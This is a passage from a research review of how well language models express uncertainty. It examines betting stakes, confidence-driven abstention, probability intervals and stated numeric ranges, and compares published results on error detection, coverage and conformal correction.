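It is less clear whether that information was about the questions or the answering models. Four of the six answering models got at least 90% of the questions right, and the other two got 22% and 38%. Always betting on the four strong models and against the two weak ones, without reading the questions, would have been right 86% of the time. A large stake may therefore show that the bettor recognised a strong model from its description, not that it judged the question well.

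Timing may also explain part of the link between stake size and accuracy. Bettors couldn't stake more than their bankroll, which had grown to an average of 4.3 million coins by the last round. Over the same four rounds, accuracy rose from 75% to 87%. Bettors could therefore stake more in later rounds, when they had also learned more about the six models. Comparing stakes within each round and for each answering model would show how much of the link remains.

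Even a perfectly informative stake would reveal at most one of an agent's two prices. Staking *x* coins at even odds is like paying 0.50 each for 2*x* tickets that pay one coin if the claim is true. If the agent's buy price is *b* and it judges bets by their worst case, it expects a profit of 2*x*(*b* − 0.50). This profit doesn't depend on the sell price, so an agent with prices of 0.70 and 0.72 has the same reason to bet as one with prices of 0.70 and 1.00, although the second agent's spread is fifteen times as wide. Finding the sell price would take a separate bet against the claim at better odds.

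The "confidence bets" in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) are even further from prices. The study ran 60 debates between ten models on policy questions. After each of three speeches, every model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. The prompt told models to think of this number as dollars, but it is a win probability, not a stake at given odds, so the results measure stated confidence.

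The two sides' chances of winning should add up to 100%, so their average confidence should be 50%. It was 73% after the opening speeches and 83% after the closing ones. In 62% of the debates, both sides ended at least 75% sure of winning. Differences in ability can't explain this, because average confidence also rose from 64% to 75% when models debated copies of themselves. When the prompt said that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, average confidence started at 50% but still rose to 57%.

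Talking about dollars evidently didn't prevent overconfidence, but Prasad and Nguyen didn't run the same debates without the dollar wording, so we don't know whether it helped. Each model was also rating its own performance, so the bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found probably raised its confidence.

### Does confidence affect what a model chooses?

A ladder of offers reveals prices only if a model's decisions depend on its confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this on 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each. They first recorded the probability the model gave its chosen answer and calibrated it. Then they asked the questions again with abstaining as a fifth option.

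GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. A rise of 10 percentage points in its earlier confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. But abstaining raised its accuracy only slightly, from 64% when it had to answer everything to 69% on the questions it chose to answer. Its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90, so answering the same number of questions, but picking those with the highest probabilities, should have given an accuracy above 80%.

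To test whether confidence causes the choice to answer or abstain, Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model. They averaged the activations over 25 high-confidence questions and over 25 low-confidence ones, then added or subtracted multiples of the difference between the two averages while the model responded to 500 other questions. Without any change, the model abstained on 28% of the 500 questions. The largest change toward high confidence reduced this to 7%, and the largest change toward low confidence raised it to 67%.

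This is good evidence that a signal inside the model controls abstention, but the signal may not be purely confidence in the answer. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. The difference they added could therefore partly encode a tendency to abstain, which would affect abstention regardless of the model's confidence in the answer.

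They also told models to abstain below a stated level of confidence. Models abstained more when the threshold was higher, but they didn't switch at the stated level. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o abstained half the time even when the threshold was 46%. A model that treated tickets this way would pay about 0.46 for a claim it considered 80% likely, and its low buy price would reflect caution rather than ignorance. The original instructions had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best. These results and the weak responses reported in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* suggest that a model's choices carry information about its confidence, but that the exact point where it switches is not a reliable measure of that confidence.

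An abstention, like a small stake, can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. But stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models tested, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities, which gives some support for using a second number. The two signals were weakly correlated (0.3 to 0.4), and in Gemma the activations just before the answer contained information about both. No single number captured everything in the model that affected its choice, though the experiment didn't test whether the missing part was epistemic uncertainty.

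## What did the comparison of intervals with single scores find?

Yang and colleagues ran the most direct comparison between the probability intervals that models state and the single scores already in use. In a letter puzzle, the interval narrowed as the model saw more examples and barely changed as random noise increased, as a spread between buy and sell prices should. On factual questions, the interval's width predicted errors about as well as a single stated confidence for GPT-5 and somewhat better for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers did not ask a model for a sell price in any of the experiments.

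These results come from the March 2026 preprint. The version that Yang and colleagues published in August at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence has the same title and abstract. The preprint gives exact values only for the error-detection results. It presents the others in charts and describes them in words, so they show the direction of an effect but not its size.

Yang and colleagues scored ProbInt, the prompt for lower and upper probabilities, in two ways. For the letter puzzle and error detection, they used the width of the interval for a single answer, which is the closest measure to a spread. For the comparison with reference probabilities, they used 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities.

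### More noise, then more evidence

The noise in the puzzle is the chance that an output letter appears in lower case. As this noise rose from 0 to 50%, GPT-5-mini's uncertainty, as measured by its stated confidence, rose roughly in line with it, and so did the entropy of the buy prices from the DeFinetti prompt. The interval widths barely changed. Pos, which uses plausibility scores and is more sensitive to noise, levelled off at high noise levels.

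To test the effect of adding examples, Yang and colleagues kept noise at 25%, generated five sets of examples at each size and ran each set five times. The model made fewer errors as it saw more examples, and the ProbInt width fell closely in line with the error rate. The scores from Pos and from Credal, which builds an interval from repeated runs, also fell. Stated confidence did not reflect the improvement. Yang and colleagues describe the uncertainty it gave as too high in one part of the paper and as rising in another.

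ProbInt passed both tests, so its width can't be a fixed margin and doesn't simply follow total uncertainty.

The comparison may be unfair to stated confidence, though. A related experiment on the same puzzle used four-letter outputs. A model that knows the rule still can't tell which letters will be in lower case, so at 25% noise its most likely exact output, all in capitals, has a probability of 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. At 50% noise, every pattern of capitals has a probability of about 0.06. But the scoring ignored case, so this model would always have been marked correct. If GPT-5-mini was rating the exact string, its low confidence was correct, but Yang and colleagues scored it on a different question. Asking for the probability that the answer was right, ignoring case, might have fixed much of the problem.

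This confusion is less of a problem for intervals. A model that has learned the rule can give 0.32 as both the lower and upper probability of the exact string, or 1 as both if it ignores case, and the interval has zero width either way.

The midpoint confound is that a midpoint near 0 or 1 forces the interval to be narrow, and whether it applies also depends on what the model thought it was rating. If the model ignored case, its midpoint moved toward 1 as it learned the rule, so the interval had to narrow. If it rated exact strings, its midpoint should have ended near 0.32, which allows a width of up to 0.63, so the narrowing would be evidence that the width tracks ignorance. Stated confidence did not follow the errors, which suggests that the model was rating exact strings, but the two prompts differ, so the model may have read them differently.

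### Right and wrong answers

The question-answering tests used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of three datasets, Yang and colleagues drew 200 questions and ran the experiment five times. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test. MAQA and AmbigQA have open-ended questions, some with several right answers. For this test, they kept only questions with a single right answer.

The main rivals to the intervals were three kinds of stated confidence. In the plain version, the model answers and states a probability. In Top-4, it gives four candidate answers with a probability for each, and the researcher uses only the probability of the top one. In the third, it writes out its reasoning before it states a confidence. The AUROCs for detecting GPT-5's errors, with standard deviations over the five runs, were:

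| GPT-5 | MMLU-Pro | MAQA | AmbigQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain stated confidence | 0.859 ± 0.019 | 0.758 ± 0.019 | 0.776 ± 0.014 |
| Top-4 | 0.873 ± 0.014 | 0.767 ± 0.009 | 0.767 ± 0.014 |
| Confidence after reasoning | 0.855 ± 0.012 | 0.770 ± 0.008 | 0.772 ± 0.010 |
| ProbInt | 0.862 ± 0.008 | 0.771 ± 0.006 | 0.771 ± 0.004 |
| Credal, five runs | 0.880 ± 0.012 | 0.775 ± 0.007 | 0.793 ± 0.013 |
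| Pos | 0.874 ± 0.022 | 0.723 ± 0.018 | 0.743 ± 0.023 |
| Share of five samples that agree | 0.765 ± 0.022 | 0.643 ± 0.006 | 0.588 ± 0.018 |
| "Is this true?", sampled | 0.685 ± 0.024 | 0.584 ± 0.004 | 0.558 ± 0.016 |

For GPT-5, ProbInt did about as well as the stated confidences, averaging 0.801 over the three datasets, against 0.797 for plain stated confidence and 0.802 for Top-4. Credal was the best method on every dataset, but it used five replies where a stated confidence used one. The baselines do not include the average of five stated confidences. In Wang and Zhang's tests on other models, that kind of averaging brought a much bigger gain than Credal did here.

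The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro favour ProbInt more:

| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MMLU-Pro | MAQA | AmbigQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain stated confidence | 0.733 ± 0.022 | 0.689 ± 0.026 | 0.669 ± 0.021 |
| Top-4 | 0.765 ± 0.023 | 0.703 ± 0.029 | 0.670 ± 0.009 |
| Confidence after reasoning | 0.683 ± 0.041 | 0.643 ± 0.014 | 0.609 ± 0.015 |
| ProbInt | 0.786 ± 0.029 | 0.730 ± 0.009 | 0.713 ± 0.019 |
| Credal, five runs | 0.747 ± 0.020 | 0.698 ± 0.020 | 0.598 ± 0.047 |
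| Pos | 0.786 ± 0.016 | 0.681 ± 0.011 | 0.678 ± 0.009 |
| Share of five samples that agree | 0.638 ± 0.015 | 0.648 ± 0.013 | 0.558 ± 0.032 |
| "Is this true?", sampled | 0.658 ± 0.020 | 0.630 ± 0.007 | 0.590 ± 0.006 |

ProbInt beat plain stated confidence by 0.04 to 0.05 on all three datasets. Each gap was more than three times its standard error, judging by the variation between runs. The gaps to Top-4 were smaller, at 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, and only the one on AmbigQA was clearly larger than that variation. Credal did worse than plain stated confidence on AmbigQA, so it did not repeat its success with GPT-5.

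The standard deviations probably understate the uncertainty in these results. If 60 of 200 answers were wrong, the choice of questions alone would give an AUROC of 0.77 a standard error of roughly 0.035. Several of the standard deviations are below 0.01, which would be very unlikely if each run had drawn new questions. The five runs therefore seem to have reused the same 200 questions, so their variation would reflect only differences in the model's replies between runs. Methods tested on the same questions share some of the error from the choice of questions, so the gaps between their scores are more reliable than the scores. Still, with one set of questions per dataset and two models that disagree, a gain of 0.04 could easily shrink on new questions.

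ProbInt had the best average rank of the ten methods, 2.33, followed by Credal (2.67), Top-4 (3.33), Pos (3.67) and plain stated confidence (4.17). ProbInt ranked higher with Gemini, where it came second, first and first, than with GPT-5, where it came fourth, second and fourth.

### Is it the second number that helps?

Where ProbInt does better, the gain may come from making the model consider a list of answers rather than from the second number. Wang and Zhang found that listing alternatives improves even ordinary probabilities. Top-4, which asks for a list of answers with a single probability each, partly controls for this. With Gemini, the average AUROC was 0.697 for plain stated confidence, 0.713 for Top-4 and 0.743 for ProbInt, so Top-4 achieved about a third of ProbInt's gain over plain stated confidence. The rest could come from the intervals or from other differences between the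 prompts.

The comparison also doesn't show whether an interval's width predicts errors better than its midpoint or lower probability does. Anyone with the replies that Yang and colleagues collected could check this by ranking the answers by each measure and seeing which predicts errors best. If the midpoint does as well as the width, ProbInt is only a better way to get a single number.

The test is also limited to questions with one right answer. Tomov and colleagues found that single scores work well on such questions, and Yang and colleagues use that finding to explain why the stated confidences worked well.

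### Questions with several right answers

DeFinetti, which asks the model for buy prices that must sum to $1.00, did best at identifying ambiguous questions. Yang and colleagues compared the entropy of its prices with three other methods on MAQA and AmbigQA. One was semantic entropy. Another asked the model directly for the probability that the question was ambiguous, and did poorly on MAQA. The third, MI-Clarifications, had the model generate clarifications of the question and calculated how much of the disagreement between the model's answers the clarifications explained.

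This is the only result from a prompt that mentions money, but DeFinetti's prices have no spread. The result also doesn't show that the money wording helped, because none of the three rival methods serves as a control by asking for ordinary probabilities over the same list. The list itself could explain much of the result. If a model lists only one answer, that answer gets the whole dollar and the entropy is zero, whereas a list of six answers allows a high entropy. Counting the listed answers would be a useful baseline.

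DeFinetti's entropy also agreed best with the entropy of Tomov and colleagues' corpus-based reference on MAQA, where its rivals were predictive entropy and MI-Clarifications.

In a harder test, a model could be marked wrong either because it didn't know the answer or because it gave a valid answer other than the one in the answer key. Yang and colleagues multiplied the DeFinetti score by the interval score rather than adding them, because the two are on different scales. The product separated right from wrong answers better than the baselines did.

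Multiplication can give an answer a score of zero, which means complete certainty, even when the answer has about an even chance of being marked wrong. For example, a model that is sure two answers are equally good might price its chosen answer at $0.50 and give it an interval of zero width. The good overall result suggests that such cases were rare, perhaps because models seldom state zero-width intervals. A weighted sum, with the weights fitted on separate questions, would avoid the problem.

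### Agreement with the corpus-based reference

Yang and colleagues also checked the intervals against the divergence that Tomov and colleagues use to measure epistemic uncertainty. ProbInt correlated more strongly with this divergence than either plain stated confidence or confidence after reasoning. In a wider comparison using the concordance index, the interval and possibility methods did consistently well across datasets and models.

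This test comes closest to checking whether an interval score measures ignorance, but how much it proves depends on which questions it used. Yang and colleagues describe the divergence in their main text as a way to evaluate uncertainty in the absence of ambiguity, but in their appendix as a way to handle questions that are both ambiguous and unfamiliar. Any good confidence score should match the divergence on questions with one right answer, so a match by the interval would show something new only if the questions were ambiguous.

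The score here also leaves out the upper probabilities, which correspond to sell prices. The result therefore supports asking for a buy price on every answer and adding up those prices, but it doesn't support asking for sell prices too.

### Disagreement between models

Another experiment on the letter puzzle used Credal with three different models instead of five runs of one model. Yang and colleagues report that the width of the interval distinguished correct outputs from incorrect ones much better than the average of the three probabilities did.

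The average was at a disadvantage because every pattern of capitals counted as correct if the letters were right, however improbable the pattern was. A four-letter output has 16 such patterns. At 25% noise, the all-capitals version should have a probability of 0.316 and the all-lower-case version only 0.004, so even a perfectly accurate average would rank many correct outputs near the bottom. The width of the interval doesn't have this problem, because it can be just as narrow around 0.004 as around 0.316 when the models have learned the rule.

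A stricter comparison would set the width against another measure of disagreement, such as the standard deviation of the three probabilities. With only three models, the standard deviation would probably rank the outputs much as the width does. The experiment is therefore evidence that disagreement between models contains information that their average loses, but it doesn't show that an interval is the best way to express that information.

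### Which answer does a model choose?

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers fit the probabilities it states. On AmbigQA they compared the answer that the model gave with the answers that four rules would select:

- the answer with the highest single stated probability
- the answer with the highest probability averaged over several clarifications of the question
- the answer with the highest lower probability
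- the answer with the highest upper probability

The model's own answer matched the highest lower probability most often.

The rules can favor different answers. Suppose answer A has an interval from 0.40 to 0.60 and answer B has one from 0.30 to 0.80. A has the higher lower probability, while B has the higher upper probability and midpoint. A is the cautious choice, and the model would pay more for its ticket.

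The comparison between lower and upper probabilities is the most informative, because both come from the same ProbInt replies. The other two rules rely on different prompts, so they might have lost because those prompts work less well. Yang and colleagues didn't include a rule based on the midpoint, which is needed to tell caution from an ordinary preference for the likelier answer. The model may also decide on an answer first and then give it a high lower probability to match. It is therefore too early to conclude that models reason cautiously, but the result does suggest that the lower probability is more than a number the model makes up on request.

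### What nobody has tested directly

Nobody appears to have run a direct test in which a model gives both prices for the same claim, or to have replicated Yang and colleagues' results. Manchingal and colleagues cite that work but don't include its prompts among their baselines. A model asked about buying and selling may draw on what it has learned about trade as well as what it knows about the claim, so it's unclear whether the gap between its two prices would behave like the width of a stated interval.

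In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), five models give the probability that a prediction market will resolve to "yes" and, separately, the probability that it will resolve to "no". The final forecast is the average of the first number and 1 minus the second. A model that answers 0.55 and 0.35 therefore gets the same forecast, 0.60, as one that answers 0.60 and 0.40, even though the first pair adds up to only 0.90. These are ordinary probabilities, not buy prices, so the shortfall could be mere inconsistency, but it would be easy to check whether forecasts with larger shortfalls are less accurate.

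Yang and colleagues' comparison also lacks confidence scores computed directly from token probabilities. Its two probability baselines use five samples to estimate how often the model gives an answer or calls it true, so each can take only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. If the model calls most of its answers true all five times, those answers tie, and each tie between a right and a wrong answer counts as half a correct ranking in the AUROC. The baselines' low scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the underlying token probabilities would have done.

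Calibration error and risk–coverage curves are missing too, and the AUROC can't show whether the intervals are wide enough. Manchingal and colleagues did run such tests, but on intervals that they computed from five fine-tuned versions of a model, not on intervals that a model stated. Their main score is 1 minus the lower probability, and they compared it with the entropy of the average of the same five versions. For Gemma-2-9B, the results were:

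| Dataset | AUROC for errors: average | AUROC for errors: lower probability | Accuracy at 80% coverage: average | Accuracy at 80% coverage: lower probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoQA | 0.806 | 0.844 | 84.5% | 85.0% |
| TriviaQA with a passage | 0.847 | 0.850 | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| TriviaQA without a passage | 0.777 | 0.833 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.944 | 0.942 | 99.5% | 99.8% |
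| ARC-Challenge | 0.834 | 0.830 | 95.0% | 95.3% |

The lower probability was clearly better at detecting errors on two of the five datasets, and accuracy at 80% coverage hardly changed. With the other two models, the largest gains in accuracy were about 8 percentage points. The lower probability had a bigger advantage in detecting when someone had replaced the passage with a wrong one. On TriviaQA its AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.68 for the entropy of the average, though on Qwen2.5-7B another measure of disagreement between the five versions did better.

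Manchingal and colleagues also sorted multiple-choice answers into 30 bins by confidence and found that the intervals contained the observed accuracy in 24 of them. Most of the misses were in the most confident bins, where the five versions agreed slightly more than they should have. This is encouraging for computed intervals, but the score in the table is in effect a buy price, so an interval from 0.40 to 0.45 gets the same score as one from 0.40 to 0.90.

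The largest gap is that Yang and colleagues didn't compare widths among answers with similar midpoints. Forecasting research shows that a measure of uncertainty can easily look good without that check. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, asked models for the probability of an event and then for their confidence in that forecast. The events came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket and resolved after the models' training data ended. Higher confidence generally didn't go with smaller errors, so a model's second number can be uninformative. The variance of repeated forecasts was more informative, but less so when it was high.

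Dai, Teehan and colleagues got better results from a small separate model that reads the question and the forecast and outputs a distribution over the event's probability. They trained it on outcomes and on how much human forecasters disagreed or, for Polymarket, how much the market price moved. The variance of its distribution rose steadily with forecast error, measured by the Brier score.

That pattern could appear even if the variance contained no information beyond the mean. A beta distribution, a standard distribution over probabilities, has variance *m*(1 − *m*)/(*s* + 1), where *m* is its mean and *s* reflects how much evidence it represents. The expected Brier score of a calibrated forecast *m* is *m*(1 − *m*), so if *s* were the same for every question, the variance would still rank the questions perfectly by expected error. With *s* = 9, a forecast of 0.50 has a variance of 0.025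 and an expected Brier score of 0.25, and a forecast of 0.90 has a variance of 0.009 and an expected Brier score of 0.09. The small model outputs a mixture of five beta distributions, so the relationship isn't exact, but showing that the variance adds anything would still require comparing questions with similar means.

Both models in the question-answering tests date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. ProbInt helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the weaker stated confidence, but did not measurably help GPT-5. If that pattern holds, intervals could matter less as stated confidence improves, but two models are far too few to tell.

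## Are the ranges that models state wide enough?

Yang and colleagues showed that wide probability intervals tend to go with wrong answers, but not whether the intervals were wide enough. Better evidence on width comes from a different task, in which a model gives a lower and an upper limit for an unknown number, such as an average salary. The *hit rate* is the share of these ranges that contain the true number. (Most papers call it coverage, which also means the share of questions a model answers in selective prediction.) Hit rates are well below the confidence levels the models state.

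### How a range differs from two prices

A range includes aleatoric uncertainty, or variation due to chance, which the spread between buy and sell prices is supposed to leave out. For 100 tosses of a coin known to be fair, a model's 95% range for the number of heads should be about 40 to 60, but its buy and sell prices for heads on the next toss should both be 0.50. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026), which trains ordinary machine-learning models to output ranges, describes the width of a range as mainly an aleatoric signal that misses most epistemic failures, such as confident mistakes on unfamiliar inputs.

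A model that gives a 95% range in effect sets a single price of 95 cents on a ticket that pays $1 if the true number is inside the range. If only 40% of its ranges contain the true number, a trader who sells it these tickets gains an average of 55 cents on each. Ranges that contain the true number less often than stated therefore show a kind of overconfidence about single probabilities.

Honest ranges are easier to reward than honest price pairs. Both ends of a range are points on one probability distribution, so the impossibility theorem for price pairs doesn't apply. The *Winkler score* is

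width + (2/α) × the distance by which the true number falls outside the range,

where α is 1 minus the level, or 0.05 for a 95% range. Lower is better, and the honest range has the lowest expected score.

Stating a range is most similar to quoting buy and sell prices when the unknown number is a share. Suppose a model says that between 10% and 20% of Germans are extremely conscientious, and treats every share in that range as admissible. It should then pay up to 0.10 for a ticket that pays 1 if a randomly chosen German is extremely conscientious, and sell the ticket at 0.20. If the true share is 30%, both prices are too low, and the spread is too narrow to include the correct price of 0.30.

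### Powers of ten

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a set of 1,000 rough-estimation questions from a school science competition. One asks how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). The answers don't depend on chance, so the width of a range should reflect what the model doesn't know or can't work out. The models gave the lower and upper limits of each range as whole powers of ten, at requested confidence levels of 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8%. The main tests used half of the questions and three small, cheap models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a fast version of Grok.

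When models were asked for ranges with 99% confidence, the ranges contained the right power of ten only 65% of the time on average. Asking for a higher confidence level barely helped. The second and third columns below show the results for GPT-4o-mini, and I explain the last column later.

| Requested level | Stated range | Range from token probabilities | Predicted by a 65% "tunnel" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
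| 90% | 63% | 85% | 59% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 62% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 64% |

For the third column, Epstein and colleagues asked for a single whole number and looked up the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens. They added the probabilities of the numbers, from most to least likely, until the total passed the requested level. If the model gives 11 a probability of 0.50, 12 a probability of 0.30, 10 a probability of 0.12 and 13 a probability of 0.05, the 90% range is 10 to 12 and the 95% range is 10 to 13. GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities evidently contained uncertainty that its stated ranges left out. The wider ranges had a better Winkler score at 95% and 99% but a worse one at 90%, where the score penalizes misses less.

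Epstein and colleagues explain the flat hit rates with a "perception tunnel". They assume that a model has a full distribution over possible answers but has access to only part of it in any one reply, and treats that part as the whole. If that part holds 65% of the probability, a range at level *c* contains 0.65 × *c* of the full distribution, so the hit rate can never exceed 65%. The last column of the table shows that this explanation fits GPT-4o-mini fairly well.

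A model that ignored the requested level and always gave the same range would fit too. Repeated replies could separate the two explanations. If each reply reflects a randomly placed 65% slice of the full distribution, the lower limit of a 95% range should land anywhere from the 1.6th to the 36.6th percentile of that distribution. Across many replies, the 2.5th percentile of those lower limits is exactly the 2.5th percentile of the full distribution, and the same method works for the upper limits. Epstein and colleagues prove that this holds for a slice of any size, but they don't report testing it on a model. If a model's ranges barely changed between replies, combining them wouldn't help, and that would be evidence against the theory.

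### Population statistics and forecasts

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, found even lower hit rates in larger models. They asked eleven models 400 questions about personality traits, health and jobs, many of them about shares of a population. They computed the answers from raw data, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in print. Each model gave an estimate and a 95% range, and nine could reason before answering.

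The ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 43%, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below 10%. Opus's median error was also much smaller, at about 23% compared with about 90% for Haiku, so its advantage may come more from better estimates than from judging its own uncertainty better. More reasoning effort made the ranges somewhat wider but had no significant effect across models on how often they contained the true value. Several models also declined many of the questions or asked for clarification. If they skipped the harder ones, these percentages are higher than they would have been had the models answered every question.

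A low hit rate can also come from estimates that are consistently too high or too low. On one set of health questions, the median estimate was 18% and the median true value was 40%. Raising those estimates would help more than widening the ranges around them.

In *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that analyse data, 39% of the 95% ranges from twelve models contained the true effect. Coverage was higher for forecasts in *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), which gave eleven models 1,000 questions about numbers in later news and a tool for searching earlier articles. The models' 90% ranges contained the outcome between 61.5% (DeepSeek v3.2) and 79.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the time. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked three of the models for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges, the models gave wider ranges at higher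 confidence levels, but not wide enough, and coverage fell further short as the level rose.

Both studies tested Opus 4.5. Its 95% ranges for population statistics contained the true value 43% of the time, while its 90% ranges for news questions contained it 65% of the time at low reasoning effort and 73% at high effort. Higher effort may have helped on the news questions because the models had background text to reason about. A model can be far more overconfident on one subject than on another, so a correction fitted on one may not work for the other.

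### Conformal correction

*Conformal prediction* widens ranges by using questions with known answers. Hobor and colleagues applied it separately to each combination of model, reasoning effort and dataset:

1. Set aside 30% of the answered questions.
2. For each of these, divide the error of the estimate by the width of the stated range.
3. Sort the *n* results from smallest to largest and take the one in position 0.95 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. Call it *q*.
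4. For a new question, replace the stated range with the estimate plus or minus *q* times the stated width.

Suppose a model estimated 12%, with a range of 10% to 14%, and the truth was 24%. The error is 12 points and the width is 4, so the result in step 2 is 3. If *q* turns out to be 3, a new estimate of 30% with a range of 27% to 33%, which is 6 points wide, becomes 30% plus or minus 18 points, or 12% to 48%.

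The method works because, if the new question resembles the old ones, its result is equally likely to have any rank among the *n* + 1 results. The chance that it is no larger than *q* is therefore at least 95%. This guarantee holds only on average over questions, so the chance for a particular question could be lower.

Hit rates rose to near 95% for most combinations. The value of *q* was typically between 2 and 5, which Hobor and colleagues describe as widening the ranges two to five times. But their formula makes the new range 2*q* times as wide as the stated one, so the ranges typically became four to ten times as wide.

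Each dataset had only 100 questions, so at most 30 could be held out to set *q*. With 19 to 38 held-out questions, *q* is the largest result, so one bad miss can determine the width of every range. With fewer than 19, no finite *q* guarantees 95%, although Hobor and colleagues treat 15 as enough.

Epstein and colleagues used a version that moves both ends of every range outward by the same amount. This brought hit rates close to the requested levels. It also improved the average Winkler score by 25% at the 90% level and 59% at the 99% level, so the benefit of fewer misses outweighed the penalty for wider ranges.

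### Do wider ranges go with larger errors?

Neither version changes which ranges are widest within a group, so the original widths have to be informative. Qin and Andriushchenko found that they were, in all eleven models. But they divided both the width and the error by the true value, which can by itself create a link between the two. If two ranges are both 10 wide and off by 5, and the true values are 10 and 100, the relative widths are 1 and 0.1 and the relative errors are 0.5 and 0.05. The model would seem to have given a wider range for the harder question, even though the widths and errors were the same for both.

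Rank correlations within one kind of question avoid this problem, and they are less encouraging. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) had models describe their beliefs about 178 statistics as probability distributions. Wider distributions went with larger errors for health statistics, but not reliably for finance or jobs. Asking for distributions may have reduced overconfidence, however. For health and jobs, over 80% of the true values fell within two standard deviations of the mean of the best models' distributions, compared with the 95% or so expected for a normal distribution. That shortfall is much smaller than the one Hobor and colleagues found with data from some of the same sources, though the models and questions differed.

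The most recent models are no better at ranking their predictions by likely error. Busch, Tacke and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to predict chemical properties and state a standard deviation for each prediction (*Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?*, 2026). On three datasets that the models had apparently not memorised, the rank correlation between stated uncertainty and error was mostly 0.2 to 0.4. Conventional methods trained on the same molecules did about as well. Showing the models 1,000 examples instead of 30 made their predictions more accurate but didn't clearly improve the ranking.

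A fourth dataset, which most of the models had partly memorised, shows a limit of widening every range by the same factor. If stated standard deviations are the right size, typical errors should be about equal to them. Sonnet 5.5's typical errors were 0.42 times its stated standard deviation on molecules whose published values at least one model could recall, and 1.27 times on the rest. Its stated uncertainty was therefore too high where it probably knew the answer and too low elsewhere. Widening every range would help with the molecules where its ranges were too narrow, but would make the ranges that were already too wide even wider.

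### Facts and hearsay

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) examined the spread of probabilities that models give for a claim, which is closer to a pair of buy and sell prices than a range for a quantity is. Models read a description of a scene and gave five estimates of the probability that a statement about it was true, with a weight for each. In separate conversations, they did the same with an extra piece of information, presented either as fact ("you learned") or as hearsay ("someone said"). The spread is the weighted standard deviation of the five estimates. If it measures ignorance, it should fall after a fact and stay higher after hearsay.

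In nine of the 15 combinations of model and settings, the spread narrowed by 5% to 23% after a fact, and was 6% to 23% wider after hearsay than after the same information presented as fact. Neither of the two small models that Jhang ran locally showed this pattern. OLMo-2-7B's spread hardly changed, and Qwen3-8B's was narrower after hearsay than after a fact. Jhang tried this analysis only after seeing the main results and points out that there was no independent measure of uncertainty to check the spreads against.

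The midpoint confound could also produce this pattern, because facts generally moved the models' probabilities further than hearsay did and may have pushed them closer to 0 or 100%.

Jhang also checked whether prices moved more after new information for statements with a wider initial spread, as they should if the spread measures how much a model has left to learn. The correlation was 0.24 to 0.31 for Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash, and weaker in the other four combinations of model and setting tested.

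These effects are much smaller than the effect of the prompt. Facts changed the average spread by less than 3 percentage points in every combination. Leaving out the weights cut the average spread from 15 points to 7 in GPT-4o-mini and from 22 to 8 in GPT-4.1-mini. A spread of 10 points therefore means little by itself, and only spreads from the same model and prompt are comparable.

### What to expect from buy and sell prices

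If prices behave like ranges, raw spreads will usually be too narrow. The evidence is most direct for claims about members of a population, where the range for a share corresponds to two prices. Overconfidence in single numbers also suggests that spreads will be too narrow. If buy prices are inflated like the confidences that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured, they will be too high for both a claim and its negation, which shrinks the claim's spread. Narrow spreads could still rank claims usefully. Correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 would be enough to pick out a group of claims that deserve checking, but not to infer much about any one of them.

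Researchers could use held-out claims to widen the spreads until the average prices for a group of claims contain the share that come true, as in imprecise calibration. Suppose a model's average prices for 200 similar claims are 0.66 and 0.74, and 60% of the claims are true. Making each spread two and a half times as wide moves the average prices to 0.60 and 0.80, which just includes the true share. Copying the conformal method directly would not work, because a ticket ends up worth either $0 or $1. For a fair coin, the right prices are 0.50 and 0.50, and widening them until they contain the outcome 95% of the time would turn them into 0 and 1.

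Lowering both prices by 0.10 would fit these claims better and keep the spread narrow. Widening makes more sense when the errors go both ways, for example if 60% of the claims are true on one topic and 80% on another, and the researcher can't tell which kind of topic a new claim belongs to. Multiplying the spread has no effect when a model quotes two equal prices, so the researcher would need to add a fixed amount instead.

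The conformal method works when the exact probability of each claim is known, as in ProbabilityBench's simulated cases, because the buy and sell prices then have to bracket that probability rather than an outcome of 0 or 1. But the factor it gives in those cases may not suit real questions, because Opus 4.5's hit rate differed so much between population statistics and news.

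## Do models' stated prices allow a guaranteed profit?

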